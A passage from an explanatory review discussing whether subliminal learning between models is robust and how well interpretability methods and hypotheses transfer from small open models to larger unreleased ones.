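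Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). It also usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. When a trait fails to pass from one model to another, the cause may therefore be the training settings as well as a difference between the models.

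### From small open models to larger unreleased ones

Outside researchers usually study small open models, while many safety questions concern larger models that only their developers can inspect. There is good evidence that methods transfer between models. Steering and probes worked on recurrent models with little change, and Lieberum and colleagues used activation patching on a model with 70 billion parameters.

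Hypotheses also transfer often enough to be useful, at least within a family. Researchers can use a small model to decide which components to examine, which features to expect or which direction to try in a larger one. They still have to check the hypothesis in the larger model, because the same procedures that worked for German and for some Llama circuits failed for Greek and for GPT-2. Studying the small model alone would not have shown which of these transfers would fail.

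The evidence does not support taking a finished explanation of one model and relying on it in a larger, unreleased one. Shao, Bello and Chen's teams transferred importance scores, vectors, features and classifiers, none of which fully explains how a model performs a task. They worked within model families, and their largest target model had 9 billion parameters. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion.

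Lack of access is another obstacle. All three teams trained their maps on the larger model's internal activity, which outsiders can't record if the model is unreleased. Outsiders can still use an explanation to predict the model's outputs, such as which kinds of question it should get wrong. A wrong prediction would count against the explanation, but a right one would support it only weakly, since different mechanisms can produce the same answers. The developer could run a stronger test by patching the components the explanation identifies, and could publish the result without releasing the model.
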